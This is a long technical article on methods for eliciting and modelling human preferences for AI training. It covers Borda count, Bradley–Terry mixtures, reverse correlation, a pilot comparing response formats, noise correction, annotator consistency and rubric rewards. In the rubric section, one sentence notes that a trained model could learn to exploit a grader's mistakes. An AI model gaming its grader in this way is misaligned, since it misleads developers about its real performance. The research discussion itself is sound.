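For average benefit, g(score) is the score itself, while for Borda count it is the share of alternatives that the person likes less. Once someone likes an output more than nearly all the alternatives, liking it twice as much barely changes that share, so Borda count gives too little weight to strong preferences.

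Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Elections also ignore how strongly people feel, and weighing one person's four points against another's one point requires a scale on which a point means the same for both people.

More awkwardly, the result of a Borda count depends on which other outputs the developer includes. Suppose 60% of readers want 100 words and 40% want 400, and she compares a 100-word summary with a 250-word one. The 100-word summary wins 60% of the time. She then adds a 650-word summary, which nobody ranks first. The 100-word summary still wins 60% of the time against each rival. But all readers prefer the 250-word summary to the 650-word one, so its Borda count rises from 40% to 70% and it takes first place, although no reader has changed their preference between it and the 100-word one.

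#### Estimating strength from repeated choices

Aiyer and Shao ask how many repeated comparisons would be enough to rank outputs by average benefit. Earlier work by Gölz and colleagues had shown that one comparison per person can be too few, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry rule, so that someone who picks A nine times out of ten prefers it more strongly than someone who picks it six times. One of their methods estimates the size of the preference like this:

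estimated lead of A = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses)

For four wins and one loss, this gives 2.08 − 1, or 1.08 points. The developer then averages these estimates across people. If two outputs are half as far apart, this method needs only a fixed number of extra repeats per person, while averaging the most obvious estimates needs about four times as many.

Consistent choices don't always show how much a person cares, though this method assumes they do. A reader who hardly minds which of two summaries he gets may still pick the shorter one every time because the difference in length is easy to see. The developer can check how much readers care by asking some of them what they would give up for the shorter version.

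### Models with more than one set of scores

If the developer suspects that people differ, she can fit a *distributional* model, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose and which predicts a range of scores for each output instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about that output. In the summary example, though, one score per length already fits the totals exactly, so nothing in the totals would lead the model to predict a wide range.

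In a *mixture* model, each person belongs to one of several types, and each type has its own scores. The method in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) takes the number of times a person picked each option, subtracts the number of times they rejected it, and uses the results to sort people into types. If readers compare all three pairs of lengths, one who wants 100 words gets +2 for 100, 0 for 250 and −2 for 400. A reader who wants 400 gets the reverse, and one who wants 250 gets +2 for 250. The types are easy to tell apart once the developer has several answers from each reader.

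Fitting such a model to anonymous totals is riskier, because different mixtures can sometimes predict the same totals. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would settle its parameters. According to *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), statisticians don't fully understand when mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are identifiable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) also describes the question as harder for mixtures than for a single set of scores.

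#### Several orderings in one language model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the mixture idea more on language models' choices than on people's. Seven models repeatedly chose between paired items from four sets of 50. They chose which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit.

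The researchers first checked whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the choices. Under such a ranking, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. The models' choices often broke this rule. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Choices can pass this test even when there is a split, as they do in both of the summary examples.

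Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Within each ranking, some answers are coin tosses:

P(A chosen over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry probability

Here α is the share of coin tosses. To test the mixture, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs, predicted the choices on them and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking.

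Needing several rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. Four of the seven models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver.

The researchers also fitted the mixture to human answers about the runaway car from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment. The largest component, with 59% of comparisons, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% fitted neither description. A single ranking would have hidden this plausible split. But the mixture assigns comparisons, not people, to components, so it doesn't show whether 26% of people always protect executives or most people do so occasionally. The researchers acknowledge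 that they have no independent evidence that the components are real.

### Finding out what people respond to

Mixture models say who agrees with whom, but not what they agree about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, recover some of the features that people respond to from the choices and the texts alone. Their method works as follows:

1. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracts one reply's list from the other's.
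2. A small neural network learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis".
4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The first three steps don't use anyone's choices. They identify what the researchers call *measurable preferences*, which are the ways the candidates differ and so the only preferences the data could reveal. The fourth step identifies *expressed preferences*, the differences people acted on.

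The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena, refusals won 31 percentage points less often, the largest effect they report for that dataset. In Community Alignment, replies that stressed sustainability won 34 points less often. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which annotators in two other datasets disliked. A developer who mixes these datasets may train on preferences that cancel each other out.

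The features captured about two-thirds as much predictive signal as a full reward model. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the features present in the pair being compared, versus 33.3% for features picked at random from those that weren't present. So the features often correspond to reasons people give, though Movva and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether a feature caused a choice or was only correlated with something that did.

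The fourth step averages over everyone, so it can hide a split too. In Community Alignment, replies that made their advice depend on the reader's own circumstances won only 1 point more often than others, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Perhaps nobody cares about this, or perhaps half of the annotators like it and half dislike it. Movva and colleagues also estimated weights for each annotator from a few of their choices, which improved predictions of their other choices. A developer could check how much these weights vary for any feature whose average effect is near zero.

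### Whether the choice format is to blame

Targets may go missing because developers show poor candidates and then fit one set of scores to everyone, rather than because forced choice hides them. If so, developers could find them with better candidates and better models.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, and asked them to judge the replies. But Movva and colleagues found that the candidate replies in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot answered at all. Those in Community Alignment differed more in topic and values, probably because the chatbot was instructed to write diverse replies.

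Choices can locate a person's target even if it was never one of the options. In an *ideal-point* model, such as the one in *One for All* (2022), each person has a target and picks whichever option is nearer. A reader who picks 100 words over 250 must want fewer than 175, the midpoint. If the developer chooses each new pair to halve the remaining range, six error-free answers will narrow the target's range from 0–640 words to a span of 10 words.

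The objection is right for a known feature such as length, but it is weaker when the developer doesn't know what to vary. If a reader wants the summary to explain what the vote means for his rent, he can say so in a description, but no choice between lengths will reveal it. Each choice also reveals so little that finding a target with many features may take far more questions than people will answer. Psychologists have studied both problems by having a computer generate the candidates.

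#### Reverse correlation

In *reverse correlation*, a researcher shows people random candidates and works out what the accepted ones had in common. Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, describe a well-known example by Gosselin and Schyns. Participants looked at images of random dots and said whether each one contained the letter S. None of them did. The researchers then calculated:

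estimated picture = average of the "yes" images − average of the "no" images

Every participant's result showed an S, although the researchers hadn't put one there and nobody had to draw it. The S appeared because people had said "yes" when the dots happened to resemble the S they had in mind.

A developer could do something similar with summaries that vary at random in length, order and tone. If 70% of the summaries a reader accepts put the vote first, compared with 40% of those he rejects, he probably wants it first. The developer still has to list the features to vary, but doesn't have to guess which ones matter.

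This method requires many answers. Gosselin and Schyns needed 20,000 from each participant. Researchers often cut this to several hundred by adding noise to a blurred picture of a face, but the results then tend to resemble that face. Roop and colleagues instead assumed that a mental picture consists of a few simple patterns and estimated only those, which gave them better pictures from fewer answers.

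Averaging can also create a target that nobody has. In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) had 99 people judge 120 faces. Differences between faces that the judges agreed on accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in judgments of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness. An average "trustworthy face" would therefore match few people's idea of one, and Albohn and colleagues build a separate picture for each person.

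#### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People

Random candidates waste most of a person's answers. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, use earlier answers to choose later candidates:

1. The computer starts with any item, such as a random animal shape.
2. It makes a random change to produce a second item.
3. A person picks the one that better fits a description, such as "giraffe".
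4. The computer keeps the winner, changes it at random and asks again.

The method borrows its name and its mathematics from a standard way of sampling with a computer, in which a formula makes the choice in step 3. It works with people if they follow this rule:

P(new item chosen) = f(new) / (f(new) + f(current))

Here f measures how well an item fits the description. The choice rule is again Bradley–Terry, with f as the exponential of the score. After many rounds, the chain visits each item in proportion to f, so it spends twice as long on an item that fits twice as well. If somebody has two quite different giraffes in mind, the chain should eventually visit both.

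Sanborn and colleagues first taught people artificial categories and recovered those categories from the participants' choices. They then mapped people's ideas of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, and of apples, oranges and grapes. These results suggest that researchers can find a target from people's choices when the candidates adapt.

But researchers often pass one chain from person to person, which again hides the differences between them. If the readers in the summary example shared a chain that moved between 100, 250 and 400 words, it would spend 43% of its time at 250 and 29% at each of the other lengths, exactly as the Bradley–Terry scores predict. Each reader needs a separate chain to reveal the split.

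#### Gibbs Sampling with People

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the choice with a slider. The slider controls one feature, such as the hue of a colour, and the person moves it until the colour best matches a word. The next person starts from that result and adjusts the next feature, and the chain cycles through the features.

The researchers compared this with Markov chain Monte Carlo with People on eight words, including "lavender", "lemon" and "chocolate". Each method produced five 30-step chains per word. A third version of the task collected ten slider settings at each step and passed their average to the next step.

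| Method | People in the chains | Answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two colours | 57 | 1 |
| Slider | 53 | 1 |
| Slider, averaged | 312 | 10 |

Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words, from 1 to 4, with about five ratings per colour. The single slider reached good colours sooner than the choices did and got higher ratings, and averaging ten settings raised the ratings further. The paper shows the average ratings only in graphs, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state. The researchers checked several other explanations for the advantage.

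| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slider questions take longer | Compared the methods by total time spent | The single slider still did better |
| The random changes were the wrong size | Tried five sizes, with 153 people | Little difference |
| The wording of the question favoured the slider | Tried three wordings, with 190 people | No clear effect |
| Choices would also gain from ten answers per step | Ran that version, with 302 people | A small gain |
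| Choices need averaging over many steps | Averaged the colours from the seventh step on | Better, but still wrong for chocolate, eggshell and lavender |

The researchers judged the colours by eye when they checked the sizes, the wordings and the averages over steps. Even so, the checks are good evidence that the slider was better for this task. Ten people choosing between two colours still produce only one bit per step, while ten slider settings can produce a precise average.

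The comparison doesn't isolate the response format, however. The slider changed one feature at a time, whereas the choice task changed hue, saturation and lightness together, and Harrison and colleagues think people may find single changes easier to judge. They also treat a slider mathematically as a choice among many positions, so one could call it a forced choice with several hundred candidates. On that reading, the result supports the view that poor candidates cause the problem. Either way, it makes sense for developers to let people adjust features that vary smoothly.

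A slider for length would expose the split among the council readers with one question each, since 40% would set it to 100, 20% to 250 and 40% to 400. But the average setting is 250, so a developer who passes the average to the next step, as Harrison and colleagues did with their colours, will again end up with a length that only a fifth of readers want. Harrison and colleagues also tested passing on the most common setting, which here would be either 100 or 400 and would still fail the 40% who want the other. The developer should store every reader's setting and look at how the settings are spread before combining them.

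## Running a pilot that compares formats on one task

Someone who sets a slider to 100 words may still ask for "a few paragraphs" when describing the summary they want. A developer can check whether this happens on their task by running a small pilot in which the same people answer in every format. Published comparisons of formats aren't enough, because they come from other tasks and often from studies in which different people used each format.

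### Setting up the pilot

Suppose the developer can recruit 60 readers and wants to compare descriptions, drawings and choices for the council summary. A reasonable plan is:

1. She lists the features she cares about, such as length, what comes first and whether there is a photograph. She then prepares finished summaries that vary in those features, including some shorter and some longer than most readers are likely to want.
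2. Every reader answers in all three formats about the same meeting. Three formats can come in six orders, and ten readers get each order.
3. One or two weeks later, the readers answer again without seeing their earlier answers.
4. An assistant turns every answer into a short note. Coders who don't know which format it came from then score the notes on the listed features.
5. The developer compares how well the formats match each other with how well each format matches itself over time.

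The pilot uses a *crossed design*, in which every person uses every format. If a different group used each format, a difference in the results might only mean that the groups wanted different things.

Balancing the order spreads the effects of tiredness evenly and shows whether one format influences the next. Thirty readers describe their summary before they see any finished ones, and thirty afterwards. If only readers who have already seen the options mention photographs, the options probably gave them the idea. A developer who can't manage six orders should still have at least one group answer the open questions first.

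#### Repeating questions

For routine annotation, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at 5% requires at least 300 items each. A pilot has far fewer questions, so it needs to repeat most of them to reach that number.

To measure test–retest reliability, the pilot has to have participants answer again from scratch. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of PRISM's participants two years later and showed them their own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it when given the chance. Accepting an old answer is much easier than writing the same one again, so the 92% doesn't measure test–retest reliability.

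Developers shouldn't expect people to be perfectly consistent when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot replies to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called the reply "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changed answers may have been "about the same" rather than a preference for the other reply.

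Consistency can look much better on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This test is lenient, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. The researchers also swapped the order of the replies in the repeats. This saves time, but if the ratings had changed, the researchers could not have told whether the delay or the new order was responsible.

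### Putting every answer into the same terms

Coders can't ignore the format when they can see a drawing, so the plan includes notes. The table shows how the woman's answers might look.

| Format | Her answer | Note for the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "About sixty words, with the budget vote first" | Wants about 60 words. Vote first. |
| Drawing | A large box labelled "vote", with three lines under it | Length unclear. Vote first. |
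| Choices | Picked 60 words over both 30 and 120, and the vote first in three pairs out of four | Wants about 60 words. Vote usually first. |

The notes for choices should follow a rule that the developer writes before seeing any data. They shouldn't just copy the features of the chosen summary, which may be far from the reader's target.

The assistant knows the format, so her expectations can still affect the notes. A second assistant should write notes for some of the same answers so the developer can check how well the two sets of notes agree.

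Coders also need separate codes for "didn't mention it" and "this format can't show it". Otherwise, readers who draw their preferences will seem not to care about honesty, which a drawing can't show. The developer should compare two formats only on features that both can show.

### Allowing for noise

Suppose the lengths that readers ask for in their descriptions correlate at 0.45 with the lengths estimated from their choices. Noise alone could produce this result, even though it looks like a strong format effect. If readers' answers vary from week to week within each format, the two formats can't match closely even if they measure the same preference.

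The repeated questions show how noisy each format is. Suppose descriptions from the two sessions correlate at 0.60 and choices at 0.70. These are their reliabilities. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula that connects them with the correlation between formats, which comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability)

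The formula works because random errors add nothing, on average, to what the two formats have in common, but they do spread out the answers in each. Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction:

corrected correlation = 0.45 / √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69

With these reliabilities, even two formats that measured the same preference would correlate at only 0.65. Noise therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but the estimate of 0.69 suggests that format may also contribute.

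Two sessions give the developer four correlations between descriptions and choices. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, combines all four to get a steadier estimate. That makes sense when the errors are independent, but readers who describe and choose on the same day may remember what they wrote, which makes the formats look more alike. It is safer to use only the two correlations that compare one session's descriptions with the other session's choices.

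For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the vote comes first, percentages are easier to read. If readers give the same answer 80% of the time when they repeat either format, and their answers also match across the two formats 80% of the time, noise is enough to explain the mismatches. Noise alone would not explain a match rate of only 60% across formats.

#### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable in small samples. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

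In the example with 60 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.22 to 0.63. Dividing both ends by 0.65 gives 0.34 to 0.97, so the formats might measure nearly the same thing or mostly different things. With 200 readers, the corrected range would be 0.51 to 0.86. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the reliabilities as exact. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, criticises the usual intervals for this and proposes one that allows for uncertainty in the correlation and both reliabilities.

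*Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities differ significantly from zero, and otherwise reporting it uncorrected. This rule is sensible for a pilot, but the developer should report the uncorrected figure in either case, so that others can see how much any correction changed it.

The developer needs to compare the averages too, because the correlation would still be 1 if every reader asked for exactly twice as many words when describing a preference as when choosing between options. If nearly all readers want about 60 words, both reliabilities may be low even though people are very consistent, because readers differ so little from one another.

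### Checking whether people have a preference at all

Unstable answers can also come from non-attitudes and constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues list these alongside two other kinds of response and suggest how to treat each:

| Kind of response | What it means | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | Leave it out or give it less weight |
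| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion while answering | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task or misused the scale | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be fully settled | Train on it |

They propose three main checks. If answers change a lot when people are asked the same question again later (*repetition*), that suggests a non-attitude. If answers change when an equivalent question is asked in other words (*rewording*), that suggests a constructed preference. If answers change when the options swap positions (*order*), that suggests people weren't making much effort.

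The question's wording has to be equivalent across formats. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can be paired with "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "Is this response accurate?" can't be paired with "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second adds a requirement.

The checks can't identify the cause for certain, since a preference that someone constructs on the spot can also change between sessions. They also miss differences in how people interpret a question when each person's interpretation stays the same. If one reader always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check.

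#### Repeated answers in PRISM

The figure of about 20% inconsistent pairs in PRISM may overstate how inconsistent people were. Of the 136 pairs with scores at least 15 points apart, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and people have good reason to score different replies differently. The breakdown covers only the inconsistent pairs, so it doesn't show how often people gave matching scores to identical replies.

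Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at the 44 cases where the prompt, reply and model were all the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases about generic content, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes. This result is less informative than it seems, because they classed cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

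Even these scores might have ordinary explanations. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, so the same greeting may have looked better beside worse replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also reports a spike of scores at 50, the slider's default position. One of the three scores for "Hi there!" was 50, so that participant may not have moved the slider.

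#### Similar prompts are not identical

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). The objection that people were responding to real differences is stronger here, because the prompts in each pair were not identical.

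But similarly worded prompts in this dataset can differ in how harmful they are. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They told it to stay on the same topic and vary the risk as much as possible.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in meaning. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about which personal details it records, so the researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, which fits the paper's totals better than the main text's definition, about 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction the researchers expected. Those answers look reasonable rather than inconsistent.

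The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test.

| Topic of both prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent after all. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first sounds more like sabotage, and people rated it 15 points higher on average, a shift that random answers wouldn't produce.

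The two app prompts have almost the same average rating, yet more than a fifth of people rated them very differently. These people may have been inconsistent, or they may have disagreed about which prompt was worse, since one specifies "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". The objection therefore explains much of the 36%, but perhaps not all of it.

A pilot can test whether wording affects answers by repeating some questions exactly and rewording others. If answers change more after rewording than after an exact repeat, the wording matters. If the average answer also shifts, people probably see the same difference between the two versions, and the developer should ask them what that difference is.

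#### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The 18.6% figure apparently comes from adding the two counts. The two halves' averages differ by 13 points, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, so even a random half of the annotators would probably flip a few labels.

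The bigger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings, rather than using repeated questions. Someone who rates a harmless privacy question 5 and a dangerous one 95 can therefore count as more inconsistent than someone who rates every privacy question 80. Filtering on this measure might remove the people who make the most careful distinctions.

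A developer should use exact repeats to decide whom to exclude, and compare the results with and without those people. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### Letting people judge the results

Consistency doesn't show that an answer is right. A reader who runs out of room and squeezes the photograph against the edge may do the same next week. A more direct check is to build something from each answer and see which result the reader likes.

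For each reader, a writer uses only the coders' notes to produce one summary from the description, one from the drawing and one from the choices. When a note leaves a detail unspecified, the writer uses the same default in every version. The reader then judges the three summaries in random order, preferably on another day, without knowing which format each came from. If two versions are identical, the developer can't learn from that reader which of the two formats is better. If all 60 readers get three different versions, each format would win about 20 times by chance, and a format would need about 28 wins to be distinguishable from chance.

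In the closest precedent, Kirk and colleagues had people talk to four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred each model's first reply, where chance would give 25%.

| Model | Picked as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with an adjustment for this person's own | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
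| Model with a written profile or demographic details of the person in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on people's ratings in general, and this would have been easy to miss without the model trained on pooled ratings. A pilot should likewise include a fourth summary based on all readers' combined answers. If readers like it as much as their own, collecting individual targets may not be worth the effort.

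The profile models wrote the shortest replies, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being picked. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the profile models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, so their poor result doesn't show that written descriptions are a bad format. In the council pilot, the developer should check whether the longest summary tends to win even among readers who asked for a short one.

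This check is itself a forced choice, so it may favour the summary built from choices, because readers will again notice whatever stands out when summaries are shown side by side. It also produces a winner even when a reader dislikes all three. The developer can reduce these problems by allowing "none of these", having some readers rate one summary at a time, and letting everyone edit their favourite. If readers still cut half the words from the winner, it wasn't the summary they wanted.

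But no single measure of success is neutral. Kirk and colleagues also collected ratings, rankings and the amount people said they would pay. The model with a person's best ratings also came first in their ranking 68.8% of the time. Without repeated measurements, it's hard to say how much of the mismatch is noise. People's behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. Choices, rankings, ratings and stated payments still all put the four models in the same order overall, so a blind check is probably more trustworthy for choosing a format for the whole project than for deciding what one reader wants.

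### Deciding what to do

The developer should write down her decision rules before she sees the results, including how large a difference would be worth paying for.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The formats match each other about as well as each matches itself, and the averages are similar | Use the cheapest format |
| The corrected correlation is near 1, but the averages differ | Use one format throughout, and let the blind check decide which level is right |
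| Each format is reliable, but the corrected correlation is clearly below 1 | Keep the answers separate, and prefer the format that wins the blind check |
| The range for the corrected correlation runs from low to nearly 1 | Recruit more people before deciding |
| One format is much less reliable than the others | Rewrite its questions and test again, or drop it |
| People contradict themselves in every format | Don't train on that feature until a more concrete question gives stable answers |
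| Descriptions change when people see the options first | Ask the open question first |
| Rewording changes answers more than an exact repeat does | Find out what people read into each version, then fix the wording |
| Readers like the combined summary as much as their own | Produce one version for everyone |
| Readers reject or heavily edit every summary | Interview them to find out which features are missing from the list |

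## Training a model on each kind of answer

Whichever format a developer picks after her pilot, she has to turn people's answers into something a training algorithm can use. Forced choices already come as the pairs that a reward model needs. Descriptions and drawings need an extra step, which usually loses some of the information in them.

| Answer | What the developer trains on | What gets lost |
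|---|---|---|
| Choice | A pair of outputs, one marked as better | The target, and how much the person cares |
| Rating | A score for one output | What was wrong with the output |
| Critique | A revised output, often paired with the original | Which of the changes the person asked for |
| Written criteria | Scores from a model that checks each output | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Made example | The example, sometimes paired with the model's own output | Which features of the example matter |
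| Drawing | The same, once someone has interpreted the marks | Conditions, and most of the wording |

### Critiques

Suppose the woman reads a 120-word summary of the council meeting and writes, "Too long, and the vote should come first." The developer can give the summary and her comment to a language model and ask for a revision. The developer can then train the summariser to imitate the revision, or add both versions to the comparison data with the revision marked as better.

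The pair doesn't record what the comment was about. If the revision is also friendlier, training will reward the friendliness too, although nobody asked for it. The revision may also change too little, for example by cutting the summary only to 90 words. Telling the language model to change nothing else helps, as does showing the woman the revision before using it. A model can also apply a critique too broadly, for example by shortening recipes after being trained on "too long." Including recipes in the training data, with full-length answers marked as better, should limit this.

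Comments can also teach a reward model how to judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studies *generative* reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. Models that learned from people's written feedback judged better than similar models that learned only from whether their verdicts were right. Ordinary reward models, which output just a number, still judged better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they gained little from being larger, while the generative ones improved a lot up to 32 billion. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains one reward model on people's choices and their reasons together.

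### Written criteria scored by a grader

If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check every output and nobody has to judge it. Rubrics extend this kind of training to tasks without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues have a grader model decide which criteria an output meets, then calculate:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

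They give "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Avoiding a "pitfall", or common mistake, has a weight of 0.9. The table shows these weights applied to an invented rubric for the council summary.

| Criterion | Weight | 60 words, vote first | 120 words, vote first, with bus fares | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the result of the vote | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
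| Has no more than 70 words | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions the bus fares | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving an opinion | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.76** | **0.55** |

The 60-word summary scores highest, as it should, and the woman could have written these criteria before any model produced a summary. But the blank page scores 0.55, higher than the 0.41 for a 120-word summary that covers everything and puts the vote last. A minimum length would fix that. A summary that invents the result of the vote could also score 0.90, unless the developer adds a criterion for accuracy and gives the grader the minutes of the meeting.

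Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and scientific questions. The 7-billion-parameter model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini graded them. In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately. In another, it read all the criteria together and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, though separate checks make it easier to see why an answer did well. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

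One experiment compared different sources of criteria. The researchers trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| A grader's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
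| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria written by a model worked about as well as those written by physicians, provided the model had seen a good answer first. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the grader with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit in this table seems to come from having a good answer to refer to.

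HealthBench also favours rubrics because it scores answers against criteria, as the training did. A match between training and test made a large difference when Bansal and colleagues trained models on ratings and choices. GPT-4o mini graded answers in both training and the test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could keep its high score. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids both problems, training with rubrics beat training with the grader's plain overall score by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

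Gunjal and colleagues tested the graders by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered copies. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the criteria, and the smallest graders improved most. This test doesn't measure whether a grader agrees with people on each criterion. A developer can measure this by having two people mark a hundred outputs against the rubric, then calculating the grader's kappa with each person on each criterion. If the two people also disagree with each other on a criterion, it needs rewriting.

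*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either alone. In another project, experts wrote the criteria for complex instructions, and the benefits carried over to AI agent tests that the models hadn't trained on. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), developers also use rubrics for images, both to create preference pairs and to train reward models.

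#### Principles inferred from choices

A developer who has only comparisons can try to recover criteria from them. A language model reads some of the pairs and proposes rules, such as "prefers shorter summaries", and the developer keeps the rules that best predict the choices in the remaining pairs. A grader can then apply those rules to new outputs. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference datasets could serve as a starting point for the rules.

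People can read and correct such rules, unlike the parameters of a reward model. But the rules have the same gaps as the candidates, so if every summary was too long, they may include "shorter is better". The woman would probably object to that rule, so the developer should show the rules to the raters before using them.

### Learning from a person's own example

The simplest way to use an example is imitation, where training makes the example's words more likely. L2D2 similarly trained robots to imitate paths that people drew. Imitation shows a model what to produce but not which of its existing behaviors to drop, and a few examples may not be enough to change those behaviors.

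Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, get more out of each example by assuming that it is better than anything the model would write. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. The model trains briefly on a few examples from one person.
2. It writes several outputs of its own for each example's prompt.
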